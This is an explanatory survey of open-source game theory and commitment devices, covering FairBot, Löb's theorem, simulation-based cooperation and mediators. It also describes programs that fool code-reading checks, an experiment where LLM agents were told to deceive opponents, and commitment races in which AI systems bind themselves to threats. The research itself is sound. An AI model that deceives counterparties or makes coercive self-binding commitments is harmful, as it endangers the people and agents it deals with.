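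A commenter thought this sacrifice unjustified. If it makes no difference under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI has no reason to find out and should make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds fully describe what people want. But if the odds describe uncertainty about what people truly want, people are better off with an AI that serves their true values than with one that maximises the designers' estimate.

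The bargain also excludes paying in counterfactual mugging if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses. An updating agent refuses to pay, so each side gets nothing. Paying would leave the tails side $100 worse off than that, so a bargaining agent refuses even the first request. In the symmetric version, both sides gain $9,900 from paying, so the bargaining agent pays. Demski had already observed in 2024 that the tails side gains nothing from the original deal, and suggested that it might still accept as part of a larger bargain.

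The rule also fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. No policy can then produce a gain under both, so the product of gains is always zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer even a policy that would do better under every other hypothesis. Broad sets of hypotheses, such as those that machine learning produces, will often contain such opposites. Demski suggests requiring agreement only within a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

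## Influence from another agent's source code: open-source game theory

The hypotheses that bargain in Geometric UDT all belong to one agent, which can examine them all. Separate agents need some way to learn about each other, and Nesov's account doesn't explain how P can tell whether Q will follow R. Open-source game theory studies agents that can do this more easily because each is a program that can read the other's source code. It is the best-developed formal theory of agents that let each other's computations influence what they do.

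### Programs as moves

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs its own player's move. It can use that text in any way. For example, it could cooperate if the fifth character is an "a".

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one while the other player's program stayed the same. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Preston McAfee described the setting in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and gave the equilibrium its name. All three found the same way to cooperate, using a program with two rules:

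1. If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

The program can make this comparison because programs can reproduce their own text. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit the copy-checking program get 2 each. If one player submitted any other program, the opponent's program would defect and that player would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

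The players need no unusual theory of choice to reach this result, because each player's program is an input to the other's. Changing one program therefore has an ordinary causal effect on the other player's move. Filan (2026), in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, observes that the programs do not calculate expected utilities, since the rule is part of their code.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). A set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on her if she replied as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, so players who read each other's code can cooperate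 in equilibrium, but the theorem also allows poor outcomes, as the folk theorem for inductive agents does.

### Why a changed comment matters

Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copy-checking programs will defect against each other if they differ only by a comment, which is a note the computer ignores, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld adds that an extra space would have the same effect, as would rewriting the rule in one of them as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players may agree on an exact text if they can talk beforehand, but those who write long programs independently, perhaps years apart, have almost no chance of producing the same one.

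A programmer could give the program a list of other source codes to cooperate with. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the programmer would then have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, when the program should be able to work this out itself. They compare a population of copy-checkers to a war between incompatible cliques.

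Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs cooperated if the other program contained a phrase meaning "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament whose winner, he thought, contained the words that other programs searched for and defected anyway.

Researchers have therefore looked for robust programs, which respond to what another program does regardless of how it is written. Robustness has no agreed formal definition, and Filan noted one difficulty with defining it by behaviour. The two wordings of the copy-checker look like trivial variants but behave differently, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

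### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two programs that each ran the other and copied its move would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues replace the simulation with a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

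Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first and both must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first, as he had. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

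□φ means "Peano arithmetic proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. So Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems harmless, as it means only that φ is true if it has a proof.

The usual argument for the theorem starts by constructing a sentence L that is equivalent to "if Peano arithmetic proves L, then φ". Self-referential sentences of this kind always exist. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ. Then:

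1. If Peano arithmetic proves L, it can also verify that proof, so it proves □L. From L and □L together, it proves φ.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. Combining this with □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ.
4. This is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic proves L. By step 1, it also proves φ.

Take two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B be the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

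1. From the text of the two programs, Peano arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. It also proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
3. Putting these together, it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

Neither program has to go first, because the proof covers both moves together. Mutual cooperation is also a program equilibrium here. A player who replaced her FairBot with another program could not get a payoff of 3, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

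### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two statements have proofs:

1. The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. The other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no defector can exploit it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program that decides by provability alone must check the other program's behaviour towards a third party in order to cooperate with FairBot and defect against a program that always cooperates.

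PrudentBot needs a stronger theory than Peano arithmetic for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists would also show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore looks for a proof of the second statement in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

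### How long the search has to be

FairBot as just defined can't be implemented, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Critch studies a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, two such programs find no proof and both defect. His bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. His result also covers programs with different limits, provided that both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

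In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the bounded theorem for Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the moves. Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the theory proves that, for every k above some number, φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then there is a threshold above which φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

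The proof fits within the limit when k is large enough. It only has to mention k, so its length grows with the number of digits in k, while the limit grows with k itself. For example, 10<sup>100</sup> has only 333 binary digits.

"Large enough" means above some threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues don't calculate. Their argument would give an upper bound, which could be far above the real threshold. The argument uses the fact that if a statement has a proof of n symbols, the theory can prove that such a proof exists, with a second proof whose length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. As a rough illustration, ignore all constants and suppose that n is the number of binary digits in k. For k = 10<sup>30</sup>, n is 100, and 100<sup>16</sup> is 10<sup>32</sup>, which exceeds the limit of k. For k = 10<sup>100</sup>, n is 333, and 333<sup>16</sup> is about 10<sup>40</sup>, which is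 well within the limit. Even a modest limit allows too many possible proofs to check one by one, so Duclaux and colleagues work out what the programs do without running them.

In his survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists the size of the threshold as an open problem and asks whether it grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. He also describes a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded theorem. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in July 2026, while checking open problems for Levine, and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

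### Proofs checked by a computer

Levine's September 2026 survey reports that researchers have formalised the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Duclaux and colleagues describe the completed work, which is about 159,000 lines long. They designed the definitions and theorems, and language-model agents wrote most of the code in about two months. This suggests a practical FairBot might use a language model to look for a proof and a checker to verify it, rather than trying every possible text.

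The formalisation settles an open problem about FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two CupodBots with large enough limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped.

To find out what FairBot and CupodBot do when they meet, Duclaux and colleagues swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. In their theory, this turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, and it turns each program into the other. FairBot therefore cooperates with CupodBot exactly when CupodBot defects against FairBot, so the two always make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate, whatever the limit on proof length.

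Duclaux and colleagues consider 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against itself. They settle 69 of the pairs. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search failed. A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but showing that no proof of up to k symbols exists may itself take more than k symbols.

The same difficulty affects a PrudentBot with a limited search. It needs a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and FairBot does so only because its own search fails. If PrudentBot can find such proofs within its limit, it cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Otherwise, it defects against both. To show that it can find these proofs, someone would have to settle the open question of whether the theory can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols. PrudentBot's good behaviour has therefore been proved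 only for unlimited searches.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program can avoid proofs if it can stop simulations from nesting endlessly. Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other program's move.

When two such programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs happens to cooperate outright. Every earlier program in the chain then copies this move, so both players cooperate. The programs in effect play a repeated game within a single round, and their strategy deliberately resembles tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

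The probability that a chain contains exactly n runs, counting the original program, is (1 − ε)<sup>n−1</sup> × ε, so the average number of runs is 1/ε. There is no maximum. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20, and about one chain in 170 will have more than 100 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among this program's drawbacks. They would matter in a tournament like the one Filan entered, which disqualified slow programs.

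A larger ε makes the program faster but easier to exploit. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always defects against it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. Cooperating gives 2, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. At ε = 1/2, a chain would have two runs on average.

Cooper and colleagues emphasise that simulation is easy to implement and works on programs that nobody understands. It may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, but anyone who has the network can run it.

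With three players, however, the simulations can multiply. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run leads to an average of 2 − 2ε new runs, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the process may never end. Simulating just one of the others, chosen at random, gives too little information. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to the others. Player 1 can fine either of them by transferring 3 from one to the other. If both cooperate and no one is fined, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 2 still gets 8 after the fine, so player 3 has to defect as well to bring this down to 5. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

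Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program simulates all the others on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start, so every simulation has fewer levels left and the process must end. These programs can achieve any payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets strictly more than her minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without a shared sequence, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. As in the earlier game with two imperfect readings, a shared random input lets the players coordinate when independent choices would fail.

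### Which programs cooperate with each other

A robust program would be of limited use if it cooperated only with programs built on the same idea. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulation-based program and CIMCIC, a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's.

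| Program | Cooperates if | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | The other text is identical to its own | Defects |
| FairBot | It proves that the other cooperates | Cooperates |
| CIMCIC | It proves that the other cooperates if it does | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | It proves that the other cooperates, and defects against DefectBot | Defects |
| Simulation-based program | It does so outright (probability ε), or the simulated opponent cooperates | Cooperates |

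Oesterheld shows that any two of the four robust programs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium. The copy-checker cooperates with none of them. Most of the proofs are short. For FairBot and the simulation-based program, the argument is:

1. If there is a proof that the simulation-based program cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulation-based program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
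3. So if there is a proof that the simulation-based program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulation-based program sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only that the other program defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the simulation-based program if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the simulation-based program cooperates with it only 5% of the time. Two programmers who chose ε and θ independently could therefore still miss out on cooperation. The results also assume unlimited proof searches, so those involving PrudentBot may not hold for programs that can run in practice.

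### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first asked models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and strategy names, and 84% of the time after they also replaced all the other names in the code with meaningless strings.

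They then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the base game. While running, a program could read its current opponent's code, and an agent could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

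The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first stage, and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, and another model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, while those for the coin game became more complex. Deceptive agents gained only moderately from cooperative ones.

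Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on its starting mix.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that language models can reach the equilibria described above. A program that plays ten rounds can reward cooperation and punish defection based on its opponent's earlier moves, without reading any code. The decline in code-reading suggests that this was easier for the agents. A single round would have been a better test, because cooperation would then have depended on reading the other program.

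### Reading everything or sharing a part

In a program game, each side can read the whole of the other, whereas Nesov's P and Q need only share R. But a shared R may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues study games where each program gets only partial information about the other. They say a player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent and makes any move she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither chooses a program at random, the possible outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

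Suppose P and Q both publish R but hide the code that determines whether they follow it. Either could stop following R without the other noticing, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. However, the theorem compares one player's options while holding the other's program fixed. Two agents with reason to think their choices of program are linked, as the choices of two copies are, could reject that comparison.

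Agents may still not need to read all of each other's source code. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs, including FairBot and CupodBot. Each program received a probability for each of the eight possible opponents, and cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs required a total probability of 80%, and the information reflected how the opponents behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough when programs required only 50%, but full transparency was necessary when they required certainty. These thresholds come from a small set of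 known programs, whereas agents who meet strangers have no such list of possible opponents. The researchers also assumed that a search fails if no one yet knows whether it would succeed.

Two copy-checkers follow a common computation, but only because they are the same program throughout. A contract R could be one part of such a program. If the other player's text is identical to its own, the program makes whatever move R returns, and otherwise it defects. R then selects the outcome, while the comparison establishes that both sides follow R. The program is brittle because the players recognise each other through this comparison, so a better R wouldn't help.

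FairBot fits Nesov's description better. Two FairBots can be seen as following one computation, the search for a proof that both cooperate. Each has its rule before the result is known and follows it whether the search succeeds or fails. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots using different theories, even contradictory ones, still cooperate if both theories can prove everything that some weaker theory proves, and the weaker theory supports Löb's argument and can prove that both theories do so. That weaker theory is a small shared part of two different agents, as R is meant to be. The simulation-based program also fits when it plays against FairBot. It has no proof search of its own, but it runs FairBot's unless it cooperates without simulating its opponent.

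But the proof has to be about the two complete programs. It must show that nothing elsewhere in Q overrides the decision to cooperate, so FairBot can't treat Q as a large unknown agent that follows a small computation. Nesov wants P to be able to rely on R without knowing this much about Q. And when FairBot meets DefectBot, there is no common computation, because DefectBot's code influences FairBot but nothing influences DefectBot.

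An agent that follows R without checking the other player risks being exploited, which FairBot avoids. If R always returns "cooperate", then a Q that obeys R cooperates unconditionally. FairBot would cooperate with this Q, but PrudentBot and DefectBot would defect against it. R could protect its followers by taking the other player's program as an input and returning "cooperate" only when it proves that the other player will cooperate. R would then be much the same as FairBot, and its followers would again need access to the other player's code.

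## Binding commitments, mediators and the race to commit first

P can rely on Q without reading Q's source code if something outside Q, such as a court or a third party that acts on Q's behalf, holds Q to its promise. Game theorists call anything that fixes a player's later action a commitment device. A commitment is useful because it changes what others do, so each player may want to commit first.

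### Conditional commitments and assurance contracts

A conditional commitment makes a player's action depend on what the other players have committed to. A shop makes one when it advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows that such promises can easily contradict each other. If two shops advertise $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who each commit to copying the other's move could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of moves is possible.

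The remedy is to let a commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action, as programs do in a program game. Suppose each shop's advertisement contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and commit to undercutting the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

One of Kalai and colleagues' examples is a divorce in which the couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, the wife gets 2 with the payoffs used earlier. If the husband's lawyer is flexible, anything else she does makes that lawyer aggressive and leaves her with at most 1. Conditional commitments can also hurt outsiders. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none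 can win customers by cutting its own, so all can charge what a monopolist would.

An assurance contract is a conditional commitment that takes effect only if enough others sign it. In the venture described earlier, a player who joins alone gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got by staying out. Suppose a contract obliges its signers to join only if both players have signed. A signer then gets 4 if the other player also signs and 2 if not, so P can't do worse by signing and doesn't need to estimate what Q will do. But someone has to count the signatures and enforce the contract.

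Larger groups face a further problem. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 3 from a cleared path, and each signer loses 2 by doing the work required of her. If the contract requires all ten signatures, a neighbour who refuses gets 0 instead of 1, so everyone has a reason to sign. But one stubborn neighbour can then block the project. If the contract requires only eight signatures and eight neighbours have signed, the other two each get 3 by refusing but only 1 by signing. So each neighbour would like to announce early that she will not sign.

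### A mediator for two drivers

Chicken has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Each driver either swerves or goes straight, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving has an expected payoff of 3 − 2p and going straight has an expected payoff of 4 − 4p. Going straight is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2, so two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both go straight and crash.

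A mediator is a party or program that chooses actions for players who voluntarily delegate to it, and its choices can depend on who has delegated. Suppose a mediator swerves for both drivers if both delegate, and goes straight for a driver who delegates alone. If one driver delegates and the other refuses, the one who refuses gets 1 if she swerves and 0 if she doesn't. She would have got 3 by delegating.

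This mediator also removes the reason to go straight. Delegating gives a driver the same payoff as going straight if the other driver chooses her own move, and 3 instead of 0 if the other driver delegates too. Once both drivers have ruled out going straight, delegating also beats swerving, by 4 to 3 against a driver who swerves and by 3 to 1 against one who delegates. The argument fails if one driver has already locked her steering wheel, because the other then gets 0 by delegating and 1 by swerving.

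The mediator needs information about who has delegated. If it swerved for every delegator, a driver could refuse to delegate, go straight and get 4. Nesov's R has the same weakness if its output can't depend on who follows it.

Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the general theory of mediators, and *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives a compact definition. The mediated game adds one option to the original game, which is to delegate to the mediator. For every possible group of players who delegate, the mediator has a rule, possibly random, for choosing their actions. In a mediated equilibrium, everyone delegates, and no player could gain by choosing her own action instead.

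Mediators can help even when one option is better for each player whatever the others do. Suppose ten people each send a job to machine A or machine B. Machine A always costs its users 1.1 each. Machine B costs its users 1 each if all ten use it, and nothing otherwise. Each person does better with B whatever the others do, so all ten choose it and pay 1 each. A mediator can pick one person at random for A and send the rest to B, which costs each person 0.11 on average. Anyone who refuses to delegate pays at least 1, because the mediator then sends the other nine to B.

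Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game, meaning one in which all players have the same options and payoffs, has a mediated equilibrium that achieves the highest possible total payoff. It is harder for a mediator to help when players differ. Davis and colleagues show that a mediator does not improve the worst-case guarantee when jobs have different sizes and machines' delays can rise in any way with their load.

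A mediated equilibrium may still fail if several players refuse the mediator together. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes a stronger equilibrium, in which no group of up to k players can make all its members better off by changing what they do. In a symmetric game with n players, a mediator can achieve both this and the highest total payoff whenever k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides n. For example, Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so the result would cover groups of up to five.

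Another kind of mediator only promises payments, and it can sometimes change the outcome without spending anything. In Chicken, it could promise driver A an extra 2 if both go straight and driver B an extra 2 if both swerve. Whatever the other driver does, A then does best by going straight and B does best by swerving, so the mediator pays nothing. According to Tennenholtz, a mediator can bring about an outcome for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual swerving is not a Nash equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay to bring it about. To get a free outcome, it has to choose which driver to favour.

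### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can support almost any outcome. They assume a game with two players, finitely many moves and payoffs that both players know. Each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the other player's device. A player can also make any move without committing, and the other player's device then can't depend on which move the player chose.

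The theorem concerns payoffs that the players could produce together, including by a shared lottery. As in Tennenholtz's theorem for programs, each player must get at least the lowest payoff the other could force on her, which is 1 in Chicken. For every game of this kind, a single collection of devices makes all such payoffs achievable, each in some Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing devices.

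In the proof, each player submits three things:

1. a joint plan, which may be a lottery over pairs of moves;
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback move.

If the two plans differ, both players make their fallback moves. If the plans are the same, the players add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw from the lottery. Suppose both drivers propose that A goes straight and B swerves if the fractional part is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so A goes straight. Neither driver can rig the draw if the other picks a number uniformly at random, because every fractional part is then equally likely. If A proposes a different plan, B falls back to going straight, and A gets at most 1 instead of an average of 2.5.

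This joint lottery allows more outcomes than the independent random choices in Tennenholtz's theorem. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, the best equal payoff rises from 3⅛ to 5.

But the theorem doesn't determine which outcome the drivers will reach. Both could swerve, one could always go straight, or they could follow a plan that makes them crash two times in three and gives each an average payoff of 1. Kalai and colleagues compare the choice to choosing among the many contracts in an estate agent's office, each valid only if buyer and seller both sign it. They expect that people who can talk beforehand will usually sign the same one. Talking helps less when the parties want different contracts.

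### Revealing a secret on conditions

Players may also fail to agree because one of them knows something that would be dangerous to reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little to satisfy a strong Country 2, which goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors in to verify its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Suppose Country 1 would gain 2 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 3 from an attack on the other place. It would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it won't attack unless it has seen the inspectors' report. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight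 a war that a settlement could have avoided.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that reveal a player's information only to players whose own devices commit them to the agreed settlement. Country 2 can then prove its strength to a Country 1 that has bound itself not to attack. If a player chooses a different device, the others punish that player without revealing their secrets. Players can then achieve any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what she could expect under this punishment, whatever her private information, including every efficient one, where nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

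Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had proved a similar result with the extra restriction that no player could gain by pretending to have different information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this restriction because they assume that players can prove what they disclose. They also assume that players start from the same probabilities and observe a common random signal.

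DiGiovanni and Clifton then construct programs that do the same job by simulating each other, as Oesterheld's simulation-based program does. With a small probability ε, a program discloses and cooperates without completing the usual checks, which makes it slightly exploitable. By using a different program, a player can gain at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01. Reading a program's code may reveal the secret it was supposed to protect, so they suggest letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a sealed box that releases only what their devices permit and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

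### The race to commit first

So far, the players have chosen their devices at the same time. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window before the other has decided can expect a payoff of 4, because the other driver then does best by swerving. Suppose each driver first decides whether to throw out the wheel or wait, and both will swerve if both wait. If only one driver commits, she gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, each gets 0, and if both wait, each gets 3. Deciding whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken with the same payoffs.

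Daniel Kokotajlo's forum post *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences face this problem in general. Such agents threaten others whom they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, however the threats arose. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so committing "first" need not mean committing earlier in clock time. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the others, even though all of them would benefit from learning more before anyone commits.

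Agents who commit early may also disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying by different bargaining rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose P and Q must divide 100 units of water, and P could use all of it but Q could use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 66.7 for P and 33.3 for Q. If P has committed to fighting for 66.7 and Q to fighting for 50, they will fight, even though both are following respectable standards of fairness.

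An agent may not be able to avoid this by promising to withdraw its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, explains that an agent known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more. Both may therefore prefer to keep their demands unconditional.

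Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. One reply is that a program could change its own code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and could prove to others that it had done so. Kokotajlo described the original claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and has since given reasons for optimism. Aggressive commitments benefit an agent only if enough others will give in, and real agents usually have learned or evolved defences against exploitation. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to handle the problem at least as well as people do, but still regards the risk as serious.

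### Racing over which commitments to accept

To solve this, Nesov suggests that agents follow contracts whose results nobody has computed yet. In Chicken, both drivers would agree to follow a contract R before either knew whether it would require both to swerve or one to go straight. Neither would then be reacting to a move the other had already fixed.

Ngo made a related claim about agreements to follow Z, the trusted third party both agents can imagine. He traced commitment races in updateless decision theory to the assumption that each agent makes its own commitments at an earlier stage of reasoning. He thought these races would disappear if agents made only symmetric commitments, such as "if you follow Z's advice, so will I".

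Soto objected that this avoids the races only by assumption, because agents can also race over whether to accept only symmetric commitments. Suppose driver A accepts only symmetric commitments and meets driver B, who has already committed to going straight. If A swerves, B gets 4 and gains by not waiting for a symmetric offer. If A goes straight, both get 0. A's readiness to crash could have deterred B only if B had learned of it before committing. Each driver therefore still wants the other to learn of their commitment and adapt to it.

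Nesov replies that contracts only describe coordination once agents have established it, and so concedes most of Soto's objection. The reply does narrow the problem, since agents who already follow an adjudicator need not race over each decision it makes for them. But they still have to choose the adjudicator, and Nesov allows an agent to check whose interests a contract takes into account before following it. P and Q can therefore each hold out for a contract that favours their own interests.

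Keeping a contract's result unknown helps only when agents also can't tell which contract favours them. Two contracts might use different remote digits of pi to choose which driver goes straight. Each contract is then worth 2.5 to both drivers, so they have no reason to disagree about which to use. But a driver who expects the other to give in can still get 4 by ignoring both contracts and committing to go straight.

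In a discussion of Soto's argument that updateless agents face a trade-off over which information to use, one commenter suggested punishing early commitments just enough to leave the committer worse off. In the game of Chicken, if the other driver has committed to going straight, you would go straight with probability r and otherwise swerve. The other driver then gets 4(1 − r), which is less than the 3 from mutual swerving if r is above 1/4. At r = 0.3, the other driver gets 2.8 and you get 0.7, rather than the 1 you would get by always swerving. Soto doubted that every agent would respond to this incentive as intended. Some might punish anyone whose idea of fairness differed from their own, and whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent using it thinks this is.

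Another proposal is a shared registry that makes every commitment tentative for a fixed time. If both drivers register "go straight", the one who registered second can still withdraw before the commitment becomes final. The registry also hides each driver's decision to withdraw or continue until the deadline, so nobody gains by announcing it early. This would prevent some crashes, but the driver who registers first keeps an advantage, and agents could commit outside the registry unless everyone refused to recognise such commitments.

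### Making failure less costly

Agents that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree on what happens if neither does. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory might instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. They can bargain as they did before, but if they fail to agree, they avoid the destruction a war would cause.

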